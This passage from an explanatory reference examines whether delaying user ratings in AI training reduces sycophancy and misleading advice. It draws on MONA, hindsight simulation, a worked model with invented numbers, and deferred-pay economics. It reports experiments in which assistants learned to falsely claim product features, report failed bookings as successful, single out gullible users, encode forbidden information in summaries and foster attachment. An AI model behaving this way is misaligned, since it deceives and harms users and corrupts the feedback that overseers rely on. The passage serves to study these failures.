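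MONA's drawback is that it loses good strategies the overseer can't recognise in advance. The MONA paper gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and top players took for a blunder. The paper also proves that MONA would lose nothing if approval were perfect. In the grid game, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the approval was less accurate. According to the paper, MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems.

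A bigger gap for user ratings is that MONA doesn't address single-step hacks, such as telling the shopper that a 4K set is 8K. The agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy and needs other methods of checking alongside it.

Farquhar and colleagues want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good beforehand and never on what it led to. This conflicts directly with the approach of Liang and colleagues, who use outcomes to correct this kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes in a task where a model first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. In their artificial data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. They trained the summary step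 with a short horizon, but based its approval on the outcome of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The summaries began to convey nationality through their tone, which was more favourable for some applicants than for others, and the frozen copy acted on it.

This experiment shows that short credit doesn't prevent hacking when the reward comes from outcomes. It is weaker evidence on whether users are better off with delayed ratings, because no human rated anything and the outcome score itself favoured the forbidden behaviour, whereas a shopper's disappointment with a supposedly 4K picture counts against the lie. The dispute partly depends on which hack is easier to catch. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks usually are, and a false specification does seem easier to find in a transcript than a month of slanted reassurance. But somebody better informed than the user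 at the end of the chat has to do the checking.

### What remains when only the advice gets credit

Giving a day-30 rating to the original advice alone limits credit to one step, as in MONA, but makes the reward depend on real outcomes, which MONA avoids. In the same diagram, a path runs from the advice to the shopper's beliefs, then to what she checks and how she remembers the chat, and then to the rating. The assistant therefore has an incentive to use its advice to shape everything along that path, though it has no such incentive with its later messages.

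It could do this by wording the advice in ways that affect the later judgement. "Most people need a few weeks before they notice the extra detail" prepares her to distrust her first impression. "If the picture ever looks odd, ask me before you change any settings" makes later contact more likely. This second phrase works much like the loan summaries, because a later message does the persuading without being rewarded for it. Training can reinforce such phrases without any planning by the assistant, as long as they appear occasionally and precede higher ratings.

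Later messages can also raise the day-30 rating when they get no credit for it. The chat on day 12 may have its own immediate rating, and telling her that the set delivers "8K quality" could please her immediately. If it also leaves her happier on day 30, training credits the original false claim with the improvement. Excluding the later message from the credit removes one incentive to send it, but the message still distorts the day-30 rating.

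It is also hard to keep the horizon short in practice. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study incentives for a system to change the people or data it will face next in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call such an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and *revealed* if the learner would pick it up with enough capacity and training.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point on the next step, so a learner that considers only the current step should refuse. Simple one-step learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, the learners often cooperated, although each was trained only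 on the current step. Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated even without the outer loop in three of five runs, because the learner's current action was correlated with its previous one.

They found something similar in a simulated news recommender, where readers grew more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top and gradually left if they disliked it. The outer loop made the system accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The simulation had these shifts built in, so it shows only that the way developers select systems can increase them. Companies do select systems, though. If a company credits ratings only to the first conversation but then keeps whichever version of its assistant has the most satisfied customers after three months, it has built an outer loop with a three-month horizon.

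Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This brought cooperation down to nearly the original level in most versions of the simple tests, but it did not work in the news recommender.

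## A worked comparison of the two effects

Outcome evidence reduces what an assistant gains from inflated advice, and later contact increases it. This section compares the two effects using a small illustrative model, built for this reference with invented numbers. The model shows how the answer changes with the conditions, but it can't determine the answer for any real product.

Suppose a rating is a weighted average of the true benefit of the advice, with weight w between 0 and 1, and the impression the conversation left, with weight 1 − w. The weight w is high if the user has seen how the advice turned out and still connects the outcome with what the assistant said. Let m be the extra rating that an inflating assistant gains over an honest one through later contact.

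Let inflated advice have 1.0 less true benefit than honest advice and make an impression that is 0.4 better. Its advantage in the rating is then

advantage = 0.4(1 − w) − w + m = 0.4 − 1.4w + m

Training favours inflated advice when this number is positive and honest advice when it is negative.

For an immediate rating, w and m are both 0, so inflated advice scores 0.4 higher than honest advice. For a delayed rating without later contact, honest advice scores higher once w, the share of the rating based on outcome evidence, exceeds 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The threshold is this low only because the harm is much larger than the gain in impression. If the harm were 0.1 instead of 1.0, w would have to exceed 0.8. Delayed ratings are therefore much better at discouraging very harmful inflation than slightly harmful inflation.

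Now suppose that each later contact adds 0.05 to m:

| Weight on true benefit (w) | Advantage of inflation without later contact | Contacts needed before inflation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | 4 |
| 0.6 | −0.44 | 9 |
| 0.8 | −0.72 | 15 |

Even at w = 1, where the impression from the first conversation no longer counts, 21 contacts would make inflation worthwhile. The theorem in favour of hindsight does not cover this case because it assumes that m is zero.

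### When to ask

The weight w changes during the rating window. Outcomes appear, which raises it, and the user forgets what the assistant told her, which lowers it. Suppose that half of the outcome evidence still missing appears every 4 days, and that she loses half of what she still remembers of the advice every 28 days. After t days,

w(t) = (1 − 2^(−t/4)) × 2^(−t/28)

This curve starts at 0, climbs steeply for the first week, peaks at 0.65 on day 12 and then declines slowly. The last column below adds an assistant that talks to the user every three days on average and again gains 0.05 each time.

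| Day of rating | w | Advantage of inflation, no later contact | Advantage of inflation, contact every three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 5 | 0.51 | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| 12 | 0.65 | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| 30 | 0.47 | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| 60 | 0.23 | +0.08 | +1.08 |

Without later contact, honest advice gets higher ratings than inflated advice from about day 2 to day 51, and the best day to ask for a rating is day 12. With contact every three days, inflated advice gets the higher ratings again from about day 23, and the best day to ask is closer to day 9.

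The result for day 60 without contact assumes that the impression lasts while the memory of the advice fades, which may be wrong. If the impression's 0.4 fades at the same rate as the memory, inflation still lowers the rating by 0.16 on day 60, and forgetting alone never makes it raise the rating again. So a lot depends on whether people forget a pleasant conversation faster or slower than they forget the promises made in it.

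### What moves the numbers

w depends most directly on how visible the outcome is. The restaurant advice that Liang and colleagues simulated covered features such as outdoor seating and where the kitchen gets its beef. A diner sees at once whether there are tables outside, but could eat there for years without learning where the beef comes from. If w is 0.9 for the seating and 0.05 for the beef, the advantage of inflation is −0.86 for the seating and +0.33 for the beef. Training on real delayed ratings could then produce an assistant that is honest about the seating but keeps lying about the beef. Hindsight simulation avoids this if it tells the rater whether the restaurant met her requirement, whichever feature she asked about.

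Visible outcomes can also be ambiguous. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on sleep and then sleeps better may be doing so only because she had a quieter month at work. The improvement should therefore hardly change her rating of the advice, which will then depend mostly on her impression of it.

It also matters whether the user can tell what would have happened otherwise. The buyer who never learned about the cheaper dishwasher lost money without noticing. In the model, failing to notice part of a loss has the same effect as a smaller loss. If the user notices half of the loss of 1.0, w has to exceed 0.44 before inflation stops working, and if she notices a quarter, w has to exceed 0.62. If she notices none of it, no delay is long enough. A shop could show her the alternatives when it asks for the rating, which would bring her closer to what Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight.

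Rereading the original advice removes most of the effect of forgetting. A company could prompt this by showing the old conversation beside the rating form. If rereading restores her memory completely, w on day 30 is 0.99 instead of 0.47, and an assistant in contact every three days gains from inflation only after day 60 instead of day 23. Rereading might also revive the good impression, but by then she can compare the advice with the television itself.

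How often the user talks to the assistant determines how fast m grows. With daily contact, honest advice wins only between about day 4 and day 9, and by 0.08 at most. Delay therefore looks much more promising for a shop's chatbot that a customer uses twice a year than for a personal assistant she talks to every day. The worst cases combine frequent contact with slow outcomes. Someone who takes weekly financial advice for two years has about a hundred conversations with the assistant before she can tell much about how the advice turned out.

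The 0.05 per contact is likely to grow if training credits later messages with part of the delayed rating. At w = 0.8 and 0.10 per contact, inflation needs 8 contacts instead of 15.

### Two theories of deferred pay

Economists have a similar problem with employees whose work takes years to judge. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019), in *Only Time Will Tell*, consider a worker who makes one hidden choice at the start, between careful and careless work. The employer then watches signals arrive, such as whether a loan officer's loans default. It scores each possible record of signals by

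L = 1 − (probability of the record after careless work) / (probability after careful work)

The informativeness I(t) is the highest score that any record could reach by time t. It never falls, because the employer keeps the whole record and can ignore later signals that add nothing. But waiting costs money, because the worker is more impatient than the employer and wants a larger bonus if it comes later. If the worker has no attractive job offer elsewhere, the best date for the bonus maximises e^(−Δr × t) × I(t), where Δr is the amount by which the worker's discount rate exceeds the employer's.

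In one of their examples, loans fail at a rate of 2 after careless work and 1 after careful work, which gives I(t) = 1 − e^(−t). If these rates are per year and Δr is 10%, the best date is after about 2.4 years. Like w(t), the formula multiplies a rising term by a falling one, so the best date again lies in the middle. But the employer's evidence is at least as good in year ten as in year two, and it pays sooner only because the worker is impatient, whereas a user's evidence can get worse. An AI system doesn't need its reward early, so if developers could preserve the user's memory of the advice, under this theory they would have little reason to ask before the outcome is clear, apart from wanting to train sooner.

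In the theory, early success can also be a bad sign. In another example, careless work succeeds half the time in every period, while careful work can succeed a third of the time in the first period and five ninths of the time in the second. The record that best indicates careful work is then a failure followed by a success. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be a lukewarm immediate rating followed by a better delayed one, which is a reason to collect both. But an assistant rewarded for the increase from the first rating to the second could learn to undersell its advice at first.

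This theory has no equivalent of m, because the worker chooses once and can't tamper with the signals afterwards. Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, study a manager who can work harder or manipulate his results. Both raise his measured performance in the short run, but manipulation can reduce the value of the firm, and that damage takes time to show. Tying his pay to performance on a given date deters manipulation before that date and encourages it on the date itself. The best contract defers pay, but he still manipulates more in his last years in office. Ratings could show a similar pattern if an assistant learns roughly when the form arrives and saves its reassurance for the days just before.

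The firm can also tie some of the manager's wealth to its performance after he retires. Marinovic and Varas find that this helps only up to a point, because he wants compensation for bearing risk in years when the firm no longer needs his effort. Their best contract therefore tolerates some manipulation. The equivalent for an assistant would be to have no contact with the user for a while before the rating. This should have fewer drawbacks than it does with managers, because no one has to compensate the assistant for the risk. But the user loses its help during that time, and she may still believe what it persuaded her of earlier.

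Research on bankers' pay suggests that the effect of deferral also depends on who sets the pay. Britain requires banks to defer some bonuses for three to seven years. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, conclude that moderate deferral reliably reduces risk-taking only when the bankers have lucrative offers elsewhere, and that very long deferral always backfires. This happens because shareholders who want the risks, expecting the state to bail the bank out, respond to the rule by changing wages and the size of bonuses, not because of anyone's memory. If a regulator forced a company to train on delayed ratings while it still profited from inflated advice, the company could likewise change the other signals it trains on.

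### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out random variation in ratings. This variation doesn't change which kind of advice scores higher on average, but it makes small differences hard to detect. Without later contact, honest advice outscores the alternative by about half as much on day 30 as on day 12, so a developer would need roughly four times as many ratings to detect the difference, and even more if people rate less consistently after a month.

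The comparison also assumes that everyone rates. Suppose that six out of ten misled shoppers notice the false claim. Those six rate the assistant 1.0 lower than they would have after honest service, and the other four rate it 0.4 higher, so the average change is −0.44. If five of the six who noticed have stopped using the shop and never rate, the average change among the remaining five is +0.12, and inflation appears to work. If angry customers are the most likely to respond, the average could instead fall below −0.44. A shop that asks only after delivery also gets no rating from shoppers who received an honest answer and bought nothing.

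Missing ratings are common in practice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues obtained a second rating for only 71 of 182 conversations, using a system that asks again only when it detects a related event. Timing also affects whether people respond. In the experiments in *When Is the Best Time to Ask Customers for a Review?*, a reminder sent the next day made customers less likely to post a product review, while one sent after 13 days made them more likely to. The 13 days are close to day 12 in the model only by coincidence. In the field experiments of *Ask for Reviews at The Right Time*, timing had little effect on what the reviews contained, which is some evidence that waiting doesn't always change people's opinions.

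The model assumes that every contact adds the same amount, which is probably too pessimistic. If each contact adds only 80% as much as the one before, m can never exceed 0.25, and no number of contacts makes inflation worthwhile when w is above about 0.46.

The model also leaves out honest uses of later contact, such as help with a refund. If honest assistants gain more from this help than inflating ones gain from reassurance, m is negative and contact strengthens the case for waiting. Cutting off all contact to keep m at zero would then make both the ratings and the service worse.

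True benefit is also fixed in the model, although later contact can change the standards by which the user judges it. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which an assistant's behaviour is acceptable only if the user does at least as well as she would have without it, by every standard she might come to hold. The false claim about the television fails this test because, by her original standard, she would have been better off without the assistant. But the test can be so strict that only an assistant that does nothing passes.

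## Training experiments with simulated users

The worked model used invented numbers, and only training can show how far an assistant moves towards making false claims when those claims earn better ratings. Researchers have tried this with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer or patient and gives the ratings. Thousands of ratings cost little to collect this way, and no real person acts on the bad advice.

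### Immediate and hindsight ratings in the shop

Besides the shop, Liang and colleagues built a restaurant guide and an adviser for online courses. Each of the three has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. For every conversation, the researchers pick a category and generate three options, each with a price and eight features that may be present, absent or unspecified. Only the assistant sees the features, though some customers see the prices.

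Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It read its conversations with the assistants of two competing shops, decided what to buy, and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. Each setting produced 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The assistants being trained were the much smaller Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For immediate ratings, the simulated customer compared the shops before learning how the purchase turned out. For hindsight ratings, Llama-3.1-70B also acted as the world model and simulated the outcome, such as whether the television had 8K, before the customer compared the shops.

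Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants on 1,200 new scenarios. They measured true utility on the shop's scale from −1 to 1 and converted satisfaction ratings of one to five stars to the same range. These are the results for Llama-2-7b in the shop:

| Training method | Ratings used in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
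| PPO | Partial hindsight, with outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the assistant writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the assistant directly on the fixed set of comparisons.

Only a purchase that lacks the required feature scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought the wrong thing. The customers still gave the assistant about 4.9 stars out of 5. The assistant trained with hindsight left its customers better off than if they had bought nothing but got about 3.8 stars, so a company choosing by ratings would have kept the assistant that harmed customers.

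With immediate ratings, PPO did significantly more damage than DPO, probably because PPO can find new answers that the reward model scores highly, while DPO is limited to the answers it was given. If so, better training methods will make flawed ratings more harmful. With hindsight ratings, both methods reached the same utility.

The smaller world model simulated outcomes less accurately, but this lowered utility by only 0.06. That is good evidence that hindsight simulation can work despite some error, at least where the outcome is a single fact about a product. Liang and colleagues expect complicated outcomes that unfold in stages to need a more elaborate simulation.

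Experiments with Llama-3-8b on restaurant and course advice found the same pattern. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training on hindsight ratings raised utility. In the shopping experiment, oracle hindsight, which also tells the customer about the options she didn't buy, aligned ratings with utility.

In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Two sets could, at $1,807 and $1,475. A third cost $953, but the table didn't specify whether it could. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could, and she bought the $953 set. The assistant trained with hindsight told her that the cheapest set's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended the $1,475 one.

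Training in the shop also affected answers on other subjects. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can spot made-up content, Llama-3-8b judged 57% of question-and-answer items correctly before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings, and 58% after training with hindsight. On its summaries, the figures were 58%, 51% and 60%. On both tasks, immediate ratings lowered accuracy more than hindsight raised it. On the hallucination tasks of another benchmark, TrustLLM, the average score went from 0.44 to 0.43 with immediate ratings and to 0.50 with hindsight.

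How much weight the hindsight result deserves depends partly on how the simulated customer rates. The instructions for the satisfaction score tell it to give one star if the chatbot "provided misleading or incorrect information". A customer who follows them will mark the assistant down once she learns that the feature is missing. A real customer might blame the manufacturer, or herself for not checking. The training comparisons used a plainer question, about which shop's service was more satisfactory, but the simulated customer still had the conversation and the outcome side by side, so w in the worked model was close to its maximum.

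### What the assistant learned to claim

A follow-up by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Machine Bullshit*, examined what the shop assistant had learned to claim from immediate ratings. In each scenario, the researchers took the cheapest of the three options, because a customer is happiest to hear that this one has the required feature. They made three versions of the scenario, in which the assistant's table listed the feature as present, absent or unspecified for that option. The table below gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was present.

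| Feature in the assistant's table | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and measured the probability it gave each answer. They concluded that training had made the model less committed to reporting the facts, more than it had confused the model about them. The statistical association between the table and the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.27.

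The biggest increase came when the table had no information about a feature. Outcome evidence may do little to deter guessing in those cases, because some guesses will turn out to be right. On the shop's scale, guessing is the better strategy whenever the feature is more likely to be present than absent. An assistant trained on outcomes would then learn to assert whatever is usually true, without mentioning that it doesn't know.

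*Machine Bullshit* also found that training on immediate ratings made *paltering*, misleading people with true statements, more frequent and more harmful. Delaying the ratings may do little to prevent this. If the assistant tells the shopper that buyers rave about the picture, and she takes this to mean 8K, the box will correct her belief. But she may conclude that she misunderstood, not that the assistant misled her.

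*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related account of users who start from a false premise. If raters prefer answers that accept the premise, the reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, and further training then makes the assistant agree more. A reward model trained on the shop's immediate ratings could similarly learn to score "yes, the cheap one has it" highly.

### Learning whom to mislead

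Williams and colleagues showed in November 2024 that training on immediate user feedback can make a model behave harmfully. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to be safe, and trained it in four settings: therapy-style chats, bookings that fail because of a technical error, advice to people considering something risky, and political questions. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations became thumbs-up training examples, and the bottom sixteenth became thumbs-down examples.

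Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging harmful habits, reporting failed bookings as successful, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The researchers designed their simulated users to reward such replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would. But it shows that safety training gives little protection when users reward them.

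Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, while the others rated harmful advice poorly. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to identify them from notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It misled them and behaved well with everybody else. It also learned to tell the groups apart when favourite colour was the only difference between them. When the opening messages were identical, it used the rest of the conversation to identify susceptible users, but less accurately. In that case, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

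This complicates the argument for waiting, because a delayed rating that is more accurate on average may still be gameable with a few people. That depends on how the susceptible 2% rate the advice a month later. Someone who lost money gambling may well turn against the assistant that encouraged it, but someone who came to rely on the assistant and has talked to it every evening since may not. If susceptible users also talk to the assistant most, the ratings of the group that training singles out will depend less on outcomes and more on later contact than other users' ratings do.

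Two remedies were unreliable. Mixing ordinary safety data into training had little effect on the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. It stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant began to discourage people from booking, which the filter caught less often. In the therapy and political settings, the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

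Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Adding safety data improved the test scores, but most of the harm remained.

In the booking case, a delayed rating would probably miss the same behaviour the filter misses. A traveller whose booking failed finds out at the airport, but one who decided not to go after the assistant questioned the idea has no failed booking to discover.

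### Polite thanks and unseen outcomes

Ratings can also mislead training when the assistant has done nothing to influence them. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that work for a simulated user by day and train each night on the attempts that seem to have gone well. The study ran 127 of these simulated careers, some lasting a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a requested product. The model's score is its average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 tasks that it never trains on.

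When the model trained on attempts that had actually succeeded, its score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then had a separate, frozen model choose which attempts to train on by reading the simulated users' reactions, and made those reactions more realistic, with vague replies and polite thanks for failed attempts. Three of the five runs collapsed on the first night to scores between 0 and 3 and never recovered. In each of those runs, the frozen model had mistaken one to three messages such as "thank you so much for trying to help me" for approval, and the model being trained had learned from them to stop buying anything.

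An improved reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On a set of recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five training runs that used it scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to what training on true outcomes achieved, and the fifth collapsed after a single misread give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty for the model trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline. If it did, delayed ratings would have the same problem, since fewer people give them than immediate ones.

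In WebShop, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used a customer-service benchmark in which the customer can't see the company's database and so can't tell whether the agent really cancelled the flight. The reader correctly judged that these customers were sincerely grateful, but about 80% of the conversations it chose as training examples were failures. After training on them, the larger model completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on examples chosen by true outcomes also lowered its overall result, to 13%. About three quarters of those examples came from airline tasks, and Kongsilp suggests that such an imbalance may narrow a model's skills, though the experiment didn't test this. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. The difference was much clearer on the airline tasks, where the model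 completed 2% after training on the reader's choices and 35% after training on true outcomes.

These results support the main premise behind delayed ratings, that feedback is much more useful when the user can see what happened. They don't test delay itself, because no user rates the same help twice. The shop and the customer-service benchmark also differ in many ways besides what the user can see.

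Kongsilp suggests that models could learn from what users do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because politeness doesn't influence these actions, but he hasn't tested this. An assistant still in contact with customers might also learn to talk them out of returning a product.

### What simulated users leave out

The results of all these experiments depend on how the simulated users behave. Liang and colleagues checked theirs by giving ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The shop preferences simulated by Llama-3.1-70B matched the majority's in all ten, and its simulated purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is reassuring for a simple shop, though ten scenarios is a small sample. Williams and colleagues, like Kongsilp, specified many of their simulated users' reactions in the design of their experiments.

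Other work suggests that the choice of simulator affects what an assistant learns. In *MIMESIS* (2026), ordinary language models playing users made the interactions unrealistically easy or hard. Agents trained with a purpose-built simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested on all nine other user models. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that uncalibrated simulators tend to agree with the assistant's mistakes, so the assistant can learn to win their approval without doing the task. A simulated user that is too agreeable would make ratings look easier to game than they are, and one that reads the whole transcript and never forgets would make hindsight look more effective than it is.

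Simulated users' perfect memory is the bigger problem for delayed ratings. A simulated shopper has the original promise in front of her when she rates, so she can't misremember it, and her standards don't drift over a month. The training experiments therefore vary the evidence about outcomes but leave out the passage of time and nearly all later contact.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant on delayed ratings while letting it keep talking to users before they gave the rating. The argument that a delay gives the assistant more influence therefore seems untested in training.

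In the closest case, Williams and colleagues had simulated users ask for advice about something risky. Each user decided whether to do it, then continued the conversation and rated the later replies too. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. But the conversation had only two turns, and training used the average of the ratings, not just the last one. The researchers also made users who took the risk enjoy it, an assumption they call unrealistic, so the outcomes users saw favoured the bad advice.

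The researchers also tried training horizons of up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but training was so unstable that they attribute this result to the training method. The result is therefore only weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

A proper test could use the same shop and vary two things independently: whether the shopper sees evidence of the outcome, and whether the assistant can contact her after the chat. Every simulated shopper would have one chat, decide what to buy, and give a single rating after a simulated month. In two of the four conditions, she would learn during that month whether the television has the feature she asked for. In one of those two and one of the others, the assistant could message her and answer her questions after the chat. The same starting model would be trained separately in each condition,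 with the late rating as its only reward.

| | No later contact | Later contact |
|---|---|---|
| **No outcome evidence** | Should match an immediate rating: happy shoppers, poor purchases | Ratings at least as high, perhaps with bolder claims in the first chat |
| **Outcome evidence** | Should match hindsight simulation: lower ratings, better purchases | The disputed case |

The main comparison is between the two conditions with outcome evidence, one with later contact and one without. Based on the PPO results, true utility should be about +0.18 without later contact, compared with −0.71 for immediate ratings. If utility stayed near +0.18 with later contact, the objection to delaying ratings would be much weaker in this setting. If it fell to about −0.27, later contact would have removed half the benefit of hindsight.

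Utility should be 0 for a returned television, the same as for no purchase. An assistant that admits its mistake and arranges a refund would then get credit for it, while one that talks the shopper out of a return would not. Otherwise the experiment would treat all later contact as harmful.

Three additions would make the result more informative:

- Training could credit the late rating either to the original advice alone or to every message. If contact does harm only when later messages get credit, developers have a simple fix.
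- The shopper could rate either with the full transcript or with an imperfect summary of it. With the full transcript, the assistant has little chance to change what she thinks it promised. Memory experiments with people could guide how much the summary loses.
- The number of later messages could vary, say from one to twelve, to show whether their effect accumulates or levels off.

The experiment would not need much computing time. Liang and colleagues trained an assistant in one or two days on a single graphics processor, after spending more than two days generating its data. Each condition would need several runs, because Kongsilp's identical set-ups sometimes ended near 55 and sometimes near 0. The harder part is keeping training stable over many turns.

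Better simulated users would also help. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on logs of real conversations to produce a private reaction and a rating after each of the assistant's replies. As reward, these ratings worked as well as a separate judge model and cut the computing needed for training by more than half. The experiment proposed here would have to leave them out of the reward because they are immediate ratings, but they could track the shopper's opinion through the month and show whether it changed when she opened the box or when the assistant wrote to her.

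*Position* proposes that companies offer an optional mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. If companies do this, the result would matter soon. People who chose that mode would probably use the assistant often and see how its advice turned out, so they would be in the disputed condition if the company trained it on delayed ratings.

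## Experiments in which people rated an AI more than once

Unlike simulated users, real people get bored, grow attached to an assistant, and forget what it promised. In several experiments, people have rated an AI more than once. Some experiments collected a new rating after each new conversation, while others asked people twice about the same help or the same model. For example, in the human study that Liang and colleagues ran alongside their training experiments, people rated an assistant's service before and after learning how their purchase had turned out.

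### Before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues' study had 200 online participants in the United States and used ten shopping scenarios drawn at random from the researchers' test cases. For each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained on hindsight ratings, both built from Llama-3-8b. Each participant saw a list of items without their features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price, or go straight to a decision, and then had one more chance to ask whatever they had skipped. After buying an item or leaving without one, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep the item or return it.

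| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings of the two assistants, given before the outcome, differed by 0.05 points, which is well within chance for groups of 100. After the outcome, people rated the assistant trained on hindsight 1.06 points higher.

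Ratings of the other assistant also became more scattered once buyers knew the outcome, with the standard deviation rising from 0.94 to 1.55, as we would expect if the assistant had misled some buyers and served others well. Customers of the hindsight-trained assistant who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have higher true utility, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among the other assistant's customers. So if an assistant is honest, a customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat is some guide to whether she will benefit.

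These figures give a rough estimate of w, the weight on true benefit in the worked model. If ratings and utility share a scale from −1 to 1, as in the training experiments, the misleading assistant's rating advantage fell from about +0.03 before the outcome to −0.53 after it, while its customers were worse off by 0.59. The model reproduces this change if w is about 0.9.

Real delayed ratings would rarely reach such a high w, because the researchers told each buyer the one fact that mattered instead of leaving her to notice it. Both ratings also came in one short sitting, with no time for memories to fade and no later contact, so the study can't show how much of the effect would last a month.

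The participants also had little at stake, because Liang and colleagues assigned them a requirement and a bad purchase cost them nothing. Someone who had spent $1,000 of her own money might be angrier about a bad purchase, or might defend it because she had paid for it. The study used only ten scenarios, with the assistants' replies generated in advance, so the 200 participants were reacting to a small set of answers. Still, the hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across the scenarios in both utility and later ratings.

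### Ratings over weeks of contact

In three of the trials, people talked to an AI many times and rated it after each conversation. These ratings were immediate, and nobody rated the first conversation again later. They are still relevant to delay because they show how people's opinions of an AI change with continued contact.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the longest of these trials. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The researchers used one to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, through humour, claims of feelings and signs of personal interest. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, from cold and formal to very warm. Participants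 talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional or political topics. After each conversation, they scored how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was, from 0 to 100.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People had tired of the relationship-seeking versions, whose scores fell by 0.17 points per session, and had come to like the relationship-avoiding ones more, whose scores rose by 0.19. Helpfulness scores hardly differed between the two and stayed stable throughout the month.

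The advantage of a warm manner shrank as contact continued, which counts against the worked model's assumption that every later contact adds the same amount to the rating. But Kirk and colleagues fixed the AI's warmth at the start and did not train the AI to keep its ratings up. An assistant trained on four weeks of ratings could learn to change its manner as the novelty wore off.

Participants' attachment, by contrast, increased. Kirk and colleagues asked them each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points per week, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by it, and 23% came to want it more while liking it less.

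Later ratings can therefore give a company different results depending on what it measures. If it asked users how much they enjoyed the conversation, the warm assistant's lead would shrink over time. If it asked how much they would miss the assistant, or counted how often they came back, the score could rise while enjoyment fell. Training on that score would reward the assistant for making users attached, whether or not they benefited.

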